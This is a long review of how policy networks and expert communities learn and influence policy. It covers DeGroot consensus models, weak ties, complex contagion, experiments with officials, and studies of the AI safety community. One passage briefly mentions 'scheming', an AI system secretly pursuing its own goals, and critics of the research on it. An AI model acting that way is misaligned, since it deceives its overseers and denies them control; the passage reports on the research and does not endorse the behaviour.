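| 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Long run | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

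The plain average of the starting estimates is 0.475, so the discussion has moved the group towards the core's view.

An actor's long-run influence is the weight that its starting estimate has in the final consensus. It equals the sum, over everyone who listens to that actor, of the listener's own influence multiplied by the weight the listener gives the actor. For the think tank, *d* = 0.1*c* + 0.5*d*, so *d* = 0.2*c*. For the evaluator, *a* = *a*/3 + *b*/3 + 0.3*c*, and since the evaluator and the company have identical positions in the network, *a* = *b* = 0.9*c*. The four influences add up to 1, which gives 0.30 for the evaluator, 0.30 for the company, 0.33 for the office and 0.07 for the think tank. Multiplying each actor's starting estimate by its influence and adding the results gives a consensus of 0.56 again.

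Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains when such a group reaches a consensus. Every member must be able to influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the estimates must not repeat in a fixed cycle. If the first condition holds, one member giving some weight to their own last estimate is enough to rule out cycles. Golub also notes that a single influential listener can make someone influential, even if hardly anyone else listens to them.

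Stubborn members have more influence in DeGroot's model. If the think tank gave 0.9 of its weight to itself and 0.1 to the office, its influence would rise from 0.07 to 0.26, and the group would settle at 0.46. If it ignored the office, everyone would eventually agree with the think tank at 0.1. The model keeps the weights fixed, but in a real committee people would probably stop listening to someone who never changed their mind.

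### Counting the same evidence several times

In the second round, the evaluator hears 0.6 from the company and 0.55 from the office, and treats these as two opinions separate from its own. But both figures partly reflect the evaluator's original 0.9, which the company gave a third of the weight and the office gave three-tenths.

The distortion can be much larger if the core members begin with the same source. Suppose the evaluator, the company and the office all start at 0.6 because they have read the same test report, while the think tank starts at 0.1 because of a different test. If the two tests are equally good evidence, a careful group would settle at 0.35. In DeGroot's model, all four settle at 0.57, so an official who consulted them at the end would find them unanimous. The figure is higher because the group counts the report three times, once through each core member, and the core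 members then keep repeating it to each other.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, it also causes people's opinions on many separate issues to line up along a single left-right spectrum. This makes it harder to identify an advocacy coalition by its shared beliefs. People might hold similar views on a dozen AI questions because of deeper values, as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect, or because they have spent years listening to the same colleagues.

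Laboratory tests suggest that many people average roughly as DeGroot described. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, put students into groups of four and gave each one a noisy clue about a hidden number. The students exchanged estimates for 16 rounds, along links shown to everyone on a diagram, and earned money for accuracy. For one lopsided network, the averaging model predicted that the four clues would have 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% of the weight in the group's estimate. The researchers measured 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. The students whose clues had 22% and 34% of the weight each had two listeners, but one of the second student's listeners was the only person who spoke to the whole group.

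No group in this first experiment reached complete agreement. Corazzini and colleagues had found that listening to many people made a person influential, which DeGroot's model does not predict. Brandts and colleagues repeated the experiment on that team's network and got results closer to DeGroot's predictions. The matter is still unsettled, since Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that neither DeGroot's rule nor a simple model of rational updating could match their laboratory data.

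People in policy often pass on a verdict instead of a probability, which can make a tightly connected core harder to correct. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) studied groups of seven people who could tell their contacts only which of two answers they thought was right. They looked for "clans", sets of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If everyone in a clan follows the majority of their contacts, once they agree they will never change their minds, even if they are wrong. The evaluator, the company and the office in the example above form a clan, so if people shared only yes-or-no opinions, the think tank would lose even its 7% influence.

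Chandrasekhar and colleagues studied 665 Indian villagers and 350 Mexican university students. When people in a clan had agreed on the wrong answer and fully rational people would have switched, the villagers stuck to it 94.6% of the time and the students 30.3%. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned carefully about where their contacts' opinions came from. AI policy specialists may be more like the students, but half the students still followed the majority.

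Even so, a large group can reach the truth by averaging its members' beliefs. According to Golub, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if the starting errors are independent and cancel out, and each person's influence shrinks towards zero. It does not if a small set of people keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) adds that groups become less accurate when people give extra weight to those with many contacts. A few dozen specialists who all follow the same few prominent people are far from meeting Golub's conditions.

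### Weak ties and structural holes

People who talk to each other constantly soon have little new to tell each other. Homophily makes this worse, because opinions may converge quickly within a group of similar people but spread slowly to other groups, as the survey *Networks* (2016) notes. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why the links that carry information between groups tend to be weak ties, between acquaintances. If you are close to two people, they will probably meet through you, so a strong tie is rarely the only link between two groups.

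Granovetter interviewed people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a contact, only about 17% saw that contact at least twice a week, and 28% saw them once a year or less. But most people have many more acquaintances than close friends, so these figures don't show that any one acquaintance is more useful than a friend. Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) studied some 20 million LinkedIn users through experiments with the site's suggestions of new contacts. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most, and the very weakest helped less.

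Granovetter also applied the idea to politics. Residents of Boston's West End failed to stop the city from demolishing their neighbourhood in the 1950s. He suggested that they couldn't organise a campaign because too few acquaintances linked their close circles of friends. This explanation was speculative, and it assumes that people pass on whatever they know.

Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, focused on people who connect separate groups. In *Structural Holes* (1992), he called a gap between two groups a structural hole. A broker who spans it hears things early, can combine ideas from both sides, and can decide what each side learns about the other. Burt used a quantity he called constraint to measure how far an actor lacks these opportunities. For actor *i*, it is the sum over all contacts *j* of (*p*ᵢⱼ + Σ *p*ᵢ_q_*p*_q_ⱼ)², where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s ties that goes to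 *j* and the inner sum runs over other contacts *q* who also have a tie to *j*.

In the four-actor example, if all ties are equal, each of the office's three contacts accounts for a third of its ties. The office reaches the evaluator directly (1/3) and through the company (1/3 × 1/2), for a total of 1/2, which is 1/4 when squared. The company also contributes 1/4, and the think tank, which has no other ties, contributes 1/9. The office's constraint is the sum, 0.61, while the evaluator's is 1.01. The office has a large advantage by Burt's measure. In DeGroot's model it had barely more influence than the evaluator, 0.33 against 0.30, because actors in that model cannot withhold anything.

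Burt (2004) asked each of 673 managers at an American electronics company for an idea to improve the firm's supply chain, and two senior executives rated the answers. Managers with contacts in otherwise separate groups tended to have better-rated ideas. Those contacts may have improved their ideas, but curious people may also seek out a wider range of colleagues.

### Ideas that need several supporters

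In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that costly, risky or controversial behaviour spreads only when people see several of their contacts adopt it. Passing on news involves little effort or risk, but backing an untested law can end an official's career, and encouragement from one distant acquaintance is unlikely to be enough.

Suppose a hundred people stand in a circle, each with ties to the two nearest people on either side, and nobody adopts an idea until two contacts have done so. Persons 1 and 2 adopt it. Person 3 knows both and joins them, then person 4, who knows 2 and 3, and so on around the circle. A new tie between person 2 and person 50 would bring news of the idea to person 50 at once, but person 50 would know only one adopter and so would not adopt it. If people replace their local ties with distant ones, news of the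 idea travels faster, but adoption may stop spreading.

Centola (2010) tested this with 1,528 people who joined online health communities he had set up. Participants received a message when one of their assigned contacts registered for a health forum. About 54% registered in networks where people's contacts were connected to each other, compared with 38% in networks with random ties. Registering for a website is a small commitment, so officials weighing a new law might need even more reinforcement or might respond to different pressures. The model also leaves out opponents, who could reinforce each other's resistance in the same way.

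Repetition is a source of error in DeGroot's model and prompts people to act in Centola and Macy's. A tightly connected core has both effects because its members hear the same ideas repeatedly. An official who hears support for testing AI models from a company, an evaluator and a colleague in another ministry may feel safe enough to propose it. If all three got the idea from one paper, their support makes the proposal politically safer but adds no evidence beyond the paper's.

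### When less contact makes a group more accurate

Using a model of scientists sharing results, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman found in 2007 that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more often right. In the model, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, sees their contacts' results, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If the new method is better but happens to do badly early on, a fully connected group may give it up, and then nobody collects the data that would have corrected the mistake. When each scientist has only two contacts, early bad results take longer to reach everyone, so someone is more likely to keep testing the new method.

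Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that this holds only for hard problems. They ran the model over a wider range of conditions and found that sparse networks helped when there were few researchers, each gathered little data, and the two methods were almost equally good. Otherwise the fully connected group was about as reliable, and faster.

Trials are much more likely to mislead people when the two methods differ only slightly. If the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, then 1,000 trials of the new one will give 501 successes on average, but chance will often shift the count by about 16. The new method will therefore look worse than the old one in nearly half of such batches. If it works 60% of the time, 1,000 trials will almost never make it look worse.

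Some questions in AI policy are easy in this sense. A test can show fairly clearly whether a model can break into a given computer network. It is much harder to tell whether a compute threshold makes disasters less likely, because disasters are rare and few people are collecting relevant evidence. Zollman's warning seems to apply better to the second question, though the scientists in his model receive regular results, and people who study compute thresholds may not.

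Dense networks can also reduce accuracy through double counting. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) recruited 1,040 people online and had them take turns, in groups of 40, guessing which of two answers was right. Each person had a private clue that was enough to be right 69% of the time. The last eight people in each group beat that figure by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks, where people had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess, but by only 4.1 points in dense networks, where the chance was 75%. In a later version, the first 32 people could not see each other's guesses. The last eight were then right more often in dense networks (72.5%) than in sparse ones (68.2%), which suggests that shared sources had lowered accuracy in the original dense networks.

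More careful reasoning would help only up to a point. In a separate theoretical paper, Dasaratha and He (2019) show that even rational people lose information when they can see several contacts but not the earlier people those contacts copied. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) describes another drawback of density. In its model, people who can learn from their contacts' experiments do fewer of their own, so the group produces less information as it becomes denser. Its members are still best off at a moderate density, because in a sparser network fewer of them would hear about each discovery.

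### Power

The people in these models have no power to sign an order, cut a budget or refuse to hand over an AI model for testing. Zollman's scientists report their data honestly and want only the right answer, and the people in Centola and Macy's circle adopt an idea as soon as enough of their contacts have. Real policymakers have more reasons to resist an idea. *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) concludes that learning rarely leads to policy change, partly because interests and the exercise of power often override what people have learned. Individuals may also learn something that their organisation never takes up.

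In DeGroot's model, people with power can change the group's conclusion by changing the weights, which the model treats as given. Suppose a new minister orders the office to stop listening to the think tank and divide its attention equally among the core. The think tank's influence falls to zero, and the group settles at 0.6 instead of 0.56, even though nobody has produced any new evidence.

Money can have a similar effect without anyone giving an order. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) added an industry funder to a model like Zollman's. The funder gives grants to researchers whose honest methods happen to produce results it likes, and those researchers then publish more and attract imitators. The field can drift towards the funder's view even though nobody is bribed and every scientist remains sincere. To detect this in a real network, a researcher would need to know who failed to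 get funding as well as who got it.

Agreement on the facts may not change policy either. The evaluator, the company and the office could all put the danger at 0.56 and still argue about who should pay for safeguards. The company may also be the only one that can install them.

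## Field studies and experiments on learning among policymakers

In DeGroot's and Zollman's models, people change their beliefs by a rule the modeller chose. To find out what officials do, some researchers have surveyed them about their contacts, and others have given them evidence and recorded what they did with it. These studies come from other policy fields, such as land use, schools, biofuel and tax collection, but they are the best direct tests of whether networks help policymakers learn and whether what they learn changes policy.

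### Planning networks in California

In *Meeting the Challenge of Learning for Sustainability Through Policy Networks*, Henry (2020) surveyed people involved in land-use planning in and around Sacramento, San Diego and Riverside County. Planning there has to accommodate a growing population without ruining the land, and it involves local governments, state and federal agencies, businesses and campaign groups. Henry found people to survey through official lists of planners, local government websites and public comments on environmental reports, and 514 of them (34%) responded. Respondents named the organisations they worked with, went to for information, and trusted. Henry recorded a tie between two organisations if anyone from either one named the other.

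To measure learning, he asked 12 questions, including how likely the planning process was to improve the region's problems and how often it produced innovative policies. He combined the answers into a score for each organisation, then estimated how the score varied with one feature of its network position while holding others constant. His main model of working relationships covers 239 organisations.

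Organisations with more contacts reported more learning in the collaboration, information and trust networks alike. Each additional collaborator was associated with an increase of about 0.01 points in the learning score. Clustering was also associated with more learning. An organisation whose collaborators all worked with each other scored about 0.56 points higher than one whose collaborators never did. Moving from the government office's clustering of 1/3 in the earlier four-actor example to the evaluator's 1 would therefore correspond to the same gain as adding about 37 collaborators. That estimate is very rough, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one twice as large. Clustering had a similar association with learning in the information network, but no clear one in the trust network.

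Organisations in stronger brokerage positions, meaning they lay on more of the shortest paths between others, reported slightly less learning in all three networks, though chance could explain so weak a pattern. Henry's results favour close-knit contacts over bridges to other groups in the old debate about which are more useful.

Organisations also reported less learning when their collaborators held different beliefs about matters such as environmentalism and the proper role of government, and when they worked more with other levels or sectors of government. But they reported more learning when their contacts were active in different areas of policy, such as transport or natural resources. Perhaps people find it easier to learn from someone with different knowledge when they share that person's goals.

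### Learning or comfort?

Henry mostly asks whether planning is going well, and he acknowledges that a high score may only show that people are comfortable. Suppose one planning department works with five like-minded organisations, agrees a plan within a year and rates the process highly. Another spends the year arguing with builders, discovers that its assumptions about commuting were wrong, and ends it fed up with the process. The second department has learned more but would probably score lower.

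Henry replies that perceived and actual learning are probably correlated, and that something that doesn't even affect perceptions is unlikely to affect actual learning. This argument is least convincing for brokers, because a broker between hostile groups may hear a great deal that contradicts its views and dislike hearing it.

The same people listed their contacts and judged the planning. Someone enthusiastic about regional planning may know more people in it and think better of it, so contacts and perceived learning could rise together even if neither causes the other.

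Lubell, Scholz and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Policy Theory with Statistical Models of Networks*, warn that ordinary regression, the method Henry used, treats organisations' answers as independent, although in a network they may depend on the answers of neighbours. They add that different measures of network position often overlap. Henry tested clustering and brokerage in separate models because of this overlap, so the apparent benefit of clustering and the slight disadvantage of brokerage may be the same finding measured in two ways.

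Oliver and Faul describe contrary evidence in *Networks and network analysis in evidence, policy and practice*. Shearer and colleagues found that health policymakers in low- and middle-income countries who had more diverse networks came across more new ideas and evidence, and made more innovative decisions. Their result may differ from Henry's because they looked at decisions rather than impressions. I expect diversity to look worse in any survey that asks people how well things are going.

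### Ties, brokers and what governments did

Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, studied the spread of school choice policies across US states. These policies let parents pick a school other than the one assigned by their address. The study focused on policy entrepreneurs, people who devote themselves to getting a new policy adopted. It used event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event, such as the passage of a law, more likely at a given time. Policy entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were significantly more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

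This is better evidence of influence than Henry's survey, but weaker evidence of learning. Contacts help an advocate whether or not the argument is right, so the result fits an advocacy coalition as well as an epistemic community. An advocate's talent may also explain both the contacts and the votes.

In Indonesia, Howlett, Mukherjee and Koppenjan (2017), in *Policy learning and policy networks in theory and practice*, mapped who exchanged scientific knowledge about biodiesel made from palm oil, a fuel that promised energy security but encouraged the clearing of forests. They listed 47 organisations, mainly from the records of meetings, and asked each about its ties. They then sorted brokers into five types:

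- A coordinator links members of its own group.
- A consultant links members of a group it doesn't belong to.
- A gatekeeper controls what reaches its group from outside.
- A representative carries its group's knowledge to outsiders.
- A liaison links two groups and belongs to neither.

The research ministry, RISTEK, dominated all five roles. It lay on about 43% of the routes that could have run through it, roughly five times the share of the next organisation. Howlett and colleagues counted 788 instances of brokerage by the ministry, 359 of them as a liaison, compared with 118 for Sawitwatch, the busiest broker outside government. Unlike the "hollow core" American networks, this one had a government body at its centre.

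Howlett and colleagues did not measure whether the ministry spread knowledge or held it back, and they say that testing for learning was beyond the scope of their research. Their map therefore shows who could have taught whom, but not whether anyone changed their mind about palm oil.

### Experiments with Brazilian mayors

Researchers can separate the effect of information from the effect of being well connected by randomly choosing who receives the information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local leaders at conventions of a national association of municipalities.

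In one experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, predicted how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each could then bid for the result of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, an offer worth very roughly $36. Most received the result whatever they offered, so the researchers could also observe officials who were less keen to have it.

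On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier belief and one-third to the study. For example, an official who expected an effect of 0.4 and then saw a result of 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3, on a scale where an extra year of high school was worth 0.2. This is the same kind of weighted average as in DeGroot's model, with a study in place of a colleague. However, about 28% of officials did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the result. Some of this may come from rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

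Officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than their sample sizes warranted. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. If reliability depended only on sample size, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. Trials elsewhere had shown that such letters get more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came, often giving up time they could have spent networking. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

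In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21. The average gain across all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, was about 4 points. Tax staff in the invited mayors' municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters afterwards, so the information seems to have spread within the town hall.

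Hjort and colleagues caution that some mayors may have acted simply because they learned that reminder letters existed, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the research findings. Mayors were also easy to persuade because the letters cost little, brought in revenue and were not obviously controversial.

### Good news and margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how likely a cash payment programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, then looked at hypothetical results from new studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether these included a result better or worse than the participant expected,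 and how wide the margins of error were.

People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to margins of error. Someone with both biases could expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than would someone who started with the same beliefs and followed the rules of probability. The biased person's 95% range for the true effect would also be 31% narrower. Hjort and colleagues also found that Brazilian officials respond too weakly to a study's precision, but they found no preference for good news, so that bias may depend on the setting.

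The policymakers began with higher and more certain expectations than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how biased the two groups were in responding to new results. This fits poorly with Haas's theory, which relies on experts to respond properly when evidence contradicts them. However, the sample included only about 80 policymakers, so Vivalt and Coville could easily have missed a modest difference.

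### American cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up with 30 American cities on 73 trials they had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. Because the evidence came from their own residents, the cities had less reason to doubt that it applied to them than a mayor in Brazil would have with a study from Peru, but they adopted a tested change in only 27% of cases.

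In a policy brief with the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare the results with the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners.

| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, possibly due to chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive effect, statistically significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
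| Introduced a new letter or email | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Changed an existing letter or email | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference, and forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the reason. When staff said they remembered a result, they were right in 14 of 15 cases. Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial, because then someone only needed to change the wording. When the trial had introduced a new letter, someone had to find the staff and time to keep sending it, and most of these cities sent nothing.

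The trials were not randomly assigned to old and new letters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap stayed about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. City employees told them that making adoption a priority for leaders would help most, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. The adoption rate was 33% where the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19% where that employee had left. A personal tie to the trial may have helped, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

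### Comparing the two designs

Hjort and colleagues invited mayors at random, so they can attribute the later difference in policy to the invitation. Henry cannot attribute learning to clustering in the same way, because organisations in a planning process that is going well may attract collaborators who know each other. Surveys repeated over several years would help to distinguish this possibility from learning through those collaborators.

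The experiments leave out most of what the network theories are about. An official alone with a tablet sees a result from a source the researchers chose, with no rival to dispute it, no friend to repeat it, and no ally who will feel betrayed if the official changes their mind. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought that fear of losing allies was one reason people cling to core beliefs. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured evidence confirming their existing beliefs, but they asked in private about a programme that few people build a political identity around.

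The Brazilian researchers also reached the mayors through a network, an association to which more than 80% of the country's municipalities belong. The mayors who came to the session heard about the letters at the association's convention, so the experiment cannot show how much the messenger mattered. To find out, researchers could randomly vary who presents the same evidence, or brief a few officials in a network they have already mapped and see which of those officials' contacts hear about it.

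### What carries over to AI policy

Officials who deal with AI probably also give new evidence some weight without accepting it outright. They may well neglect uncertainty too. If one evaluator tests a model 20 times and another tests it 600 times, a minister may treat the results as almost equally reliable. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of margins of error. Evaluators could easily report sample sizes too.

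Existing routines seem likely to matter in AI policy too. A government AI office that already tests models for hacking ability can add a better test fairly easily. A licensing system would need new staff, powers and money, and might not be adopted even if its supporters had excellent evidence.

Other features of these studies are harder to transfer to AI policy. A city can find out within months whether a letter made people pay their fines, but evidence on compute thresholds is much harder to get. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters more or less alone, whereas a law on AI has to get through a legislature and often past companies that know more about the technology than the government does. There are also too few government AI offices for an experiment like the Brazilian one, which could draw on thousands of mayors.

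The American results make it harder to infer regulatory capture from a government's failure to act. The cities had cheap, tested improvements that no industry was lobbying against, yet they failed to adopt most of the ones that worked. When a well-supported AI proposal goes nowhere, the reason may be company influence, but it may also be that nobody was responsible for carrying it out.

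## Histories and interviews from the AI safety community

The evidence on AI comes from studies of the safety community's forums and papers, and from interviews and surveys of its members. Much of it bears on whether these people are an epistemic community in Haas's sense or just worry about the same thing, which has to be established before claiming that experts persuaded anyone. Nobody has randomly chosen which ministers hear from AI safety researchers, as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian mayors.

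### How the community passes on its ideas

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University published a study of AI safety as an emerging field. They examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", which sustains itself through how it recruits people and produces knowledge.

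Histories and interviews trace three ideas behind the AI safety community. Effective altruism gave the community a way to rank causes. Existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, gave it a cause that could outrank nearly all the others. AI safety is the attempt to reduce existential risk from AI. The worry about AI is older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

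Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways of passing these ideas on, and examples of each are easy to find outside their study. Online community-building includes career advice and forums such as LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A job in AI alignment isn't enough. The rule probably improves the discussion, but it also lets current members decide which work is good enough.

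Surveys turn researchers' private guesses about AI into figures that people can quote. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about the future of their field, and its *FAQ* reports that the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Some researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean, so a campaigner and a sceptic can each quote a different but accurate figure. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the subject itself because they think speculation about the future distracts people from present harms.

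Research papers spread concepts as well as findings. One concept is "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer quotes a team of critics who note that a small, overlapping and close-knit set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour. They compare these authors with the ape-language researchers of fifty years ago, whose hopes biased their observations. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously.

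Prizes draw people towards neglected questions. In April 2024 the AI Impacts blog announced $25,000 in prizes for essays on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, and it named the winners in October. The topic and the winning essays showed entrants what work the organisers thought was worth doing.

Most academic fields have forums, shared concepts and prizes, so none of this is evidence that the community's beliefs are wrong. It also isn't quite evidence of an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Ahmed and colleagues define the term by shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which leaves out two of Haas's requirements, agreement about causes and a common policy aim.

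### Rival experts

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out the researchers and activists who work on AI's present harms, often under the name of AI ethics. Schopmans (2026) studies competition between such groups in *The global governance of … what exactly?*. He argues that "AI" became a subject of global policy through a fight between rival epistemic communities over what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it. In his account, experts did more than advise on a problem that governments had already noticed.

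The definition of AI affects which experts a government needs. If AI means software that decides who gets a loan or a job, the obvious problem is unfairness, and a civil rights regulator can handle it. If AI means general-purpose models that may acquire dangerous skills, a government needs people who can test for those skills, and will hire from a different community. The dispute over the word "safety" is similar. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased hiring software would then qualify, but they argue that AI safety researchers and organisations often don't talk about their field that way.

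This complicates Haas's theory. A minister who doesn't understand AI still has to choose which experts to ask, and may choose the group whose definition suits the government. Schopmans's claim is hard to refute, though, because almost any outcome can look like the result of a struggle over definitions. The American turnaround in the spring of 2026 seems to have resulted more from a model's hacking ability than from anyone's definition of AI.

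### Belfield's more favourable account

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Haas's concept of an epistemic community to AI researchers before most governments took an interest. He treated researchers, engineers, students and campaigners in the United States and Europe as one such community and assessed it against the conditions for influence that Cross had collected. He judged that AI was new and uncertain, and that its experts could reach top officials and executives, had respected data on matters such as biased software, had entered the debate early, and seemed more united than their opponents. He expected their access to last but thought their opportunity might shrink as the terms of debate settled and the subject became more political.

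Belfield's examples fit the theory less well than his argument suggests. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. In both cases the experts threatened to withhold their work or cooperation. Belfield recognises this and offers a second explanation based on the bargaining power of workers, who were scarce enough to command salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 with little experience.

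Researchers achieved less where they had no labour to withhold. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and campaigners helped put the subject on the agenda of a UN arms control forum, but states had not agreed to a ban. The European Union is a better example of influence through knowledge. A senior commissioner indicated that its AI rules would build on the work of a group of 52 experts, though the Commission had appointed the group and not all its members were researchers.

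Belfield asserts that members share causal beliefs and standards of validity, but he doesn't measure either. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was describing a group he belonged to.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a student thesis at William & Mary, blames competition between great powers for the community's limited influence on policy. It compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and finds that the community had many features of an epistemic community but won no lasting influence in either country. Under Biden, American officials were receptive at first, but political division and pressure to deregulate later prevailed. China's government supported ethical principles for AI and gave some experts official roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

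The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a more encouraging account of China, in which a few scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on extinction risk, which made the subject respectable, though still secondary to economic growth. After Britain and the United States created their institutes, well-connected Chinese experts developed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, that could take part in international discussions. The existence of foreign institutes seems to have helped these experts. But an organisation that speaks to foreigners may have little effect on domestic rules, so Kalish could still be right about those.

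The thesis's design makes its main claim hard to establish. Both countries are in the rivalry, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without it. The change of president explains the American reversal about as well as the rivalry does, and is the explanation Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would have expected. A comparison with Britain, which has many of the same experts but less of a stake in the rivalry, would be more informative.

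### Interviews about company influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) presents companies as a more direct obstacle. The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four think tank staff in the European Union and Britain. The researchers deliberately did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

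They showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered in AI policy.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and public events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
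| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with submissions | 1 |

The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, but a channel that came up often was not necessarily powerful. Agenda-setting is also a broad category, and the list may have prompted some answers. The examples are more useful than the counts. Some interviewees worried that companies' own safety rules, such as Anthropic's, and the voluntary promises of 2023 were in effect determining what governments would later regulate. Others described companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold,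 which would subject fewer models to the stricter rules.

One interviewee said that companies can support academics whose sincere views already suit them. In Holman and Bruner's model, funding shifts a field in this way even though every researcher is honest. Evidence that researchers believe what they say therefore cannot rule out capture, because a company does not need to corrupt a researcher who already agrees with it.

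Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority expected that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Between them, interviewees suggested 14 different goals for regulation, and people who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about whether a given law goes against it.

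### What insiders know

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 because he thought many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations. He found more disagreement than he expected. Nine thought the field relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, eight called it too insular, four said that too many members adopt the views of a few leaders, and three thought it was too close to the leading AI companies.

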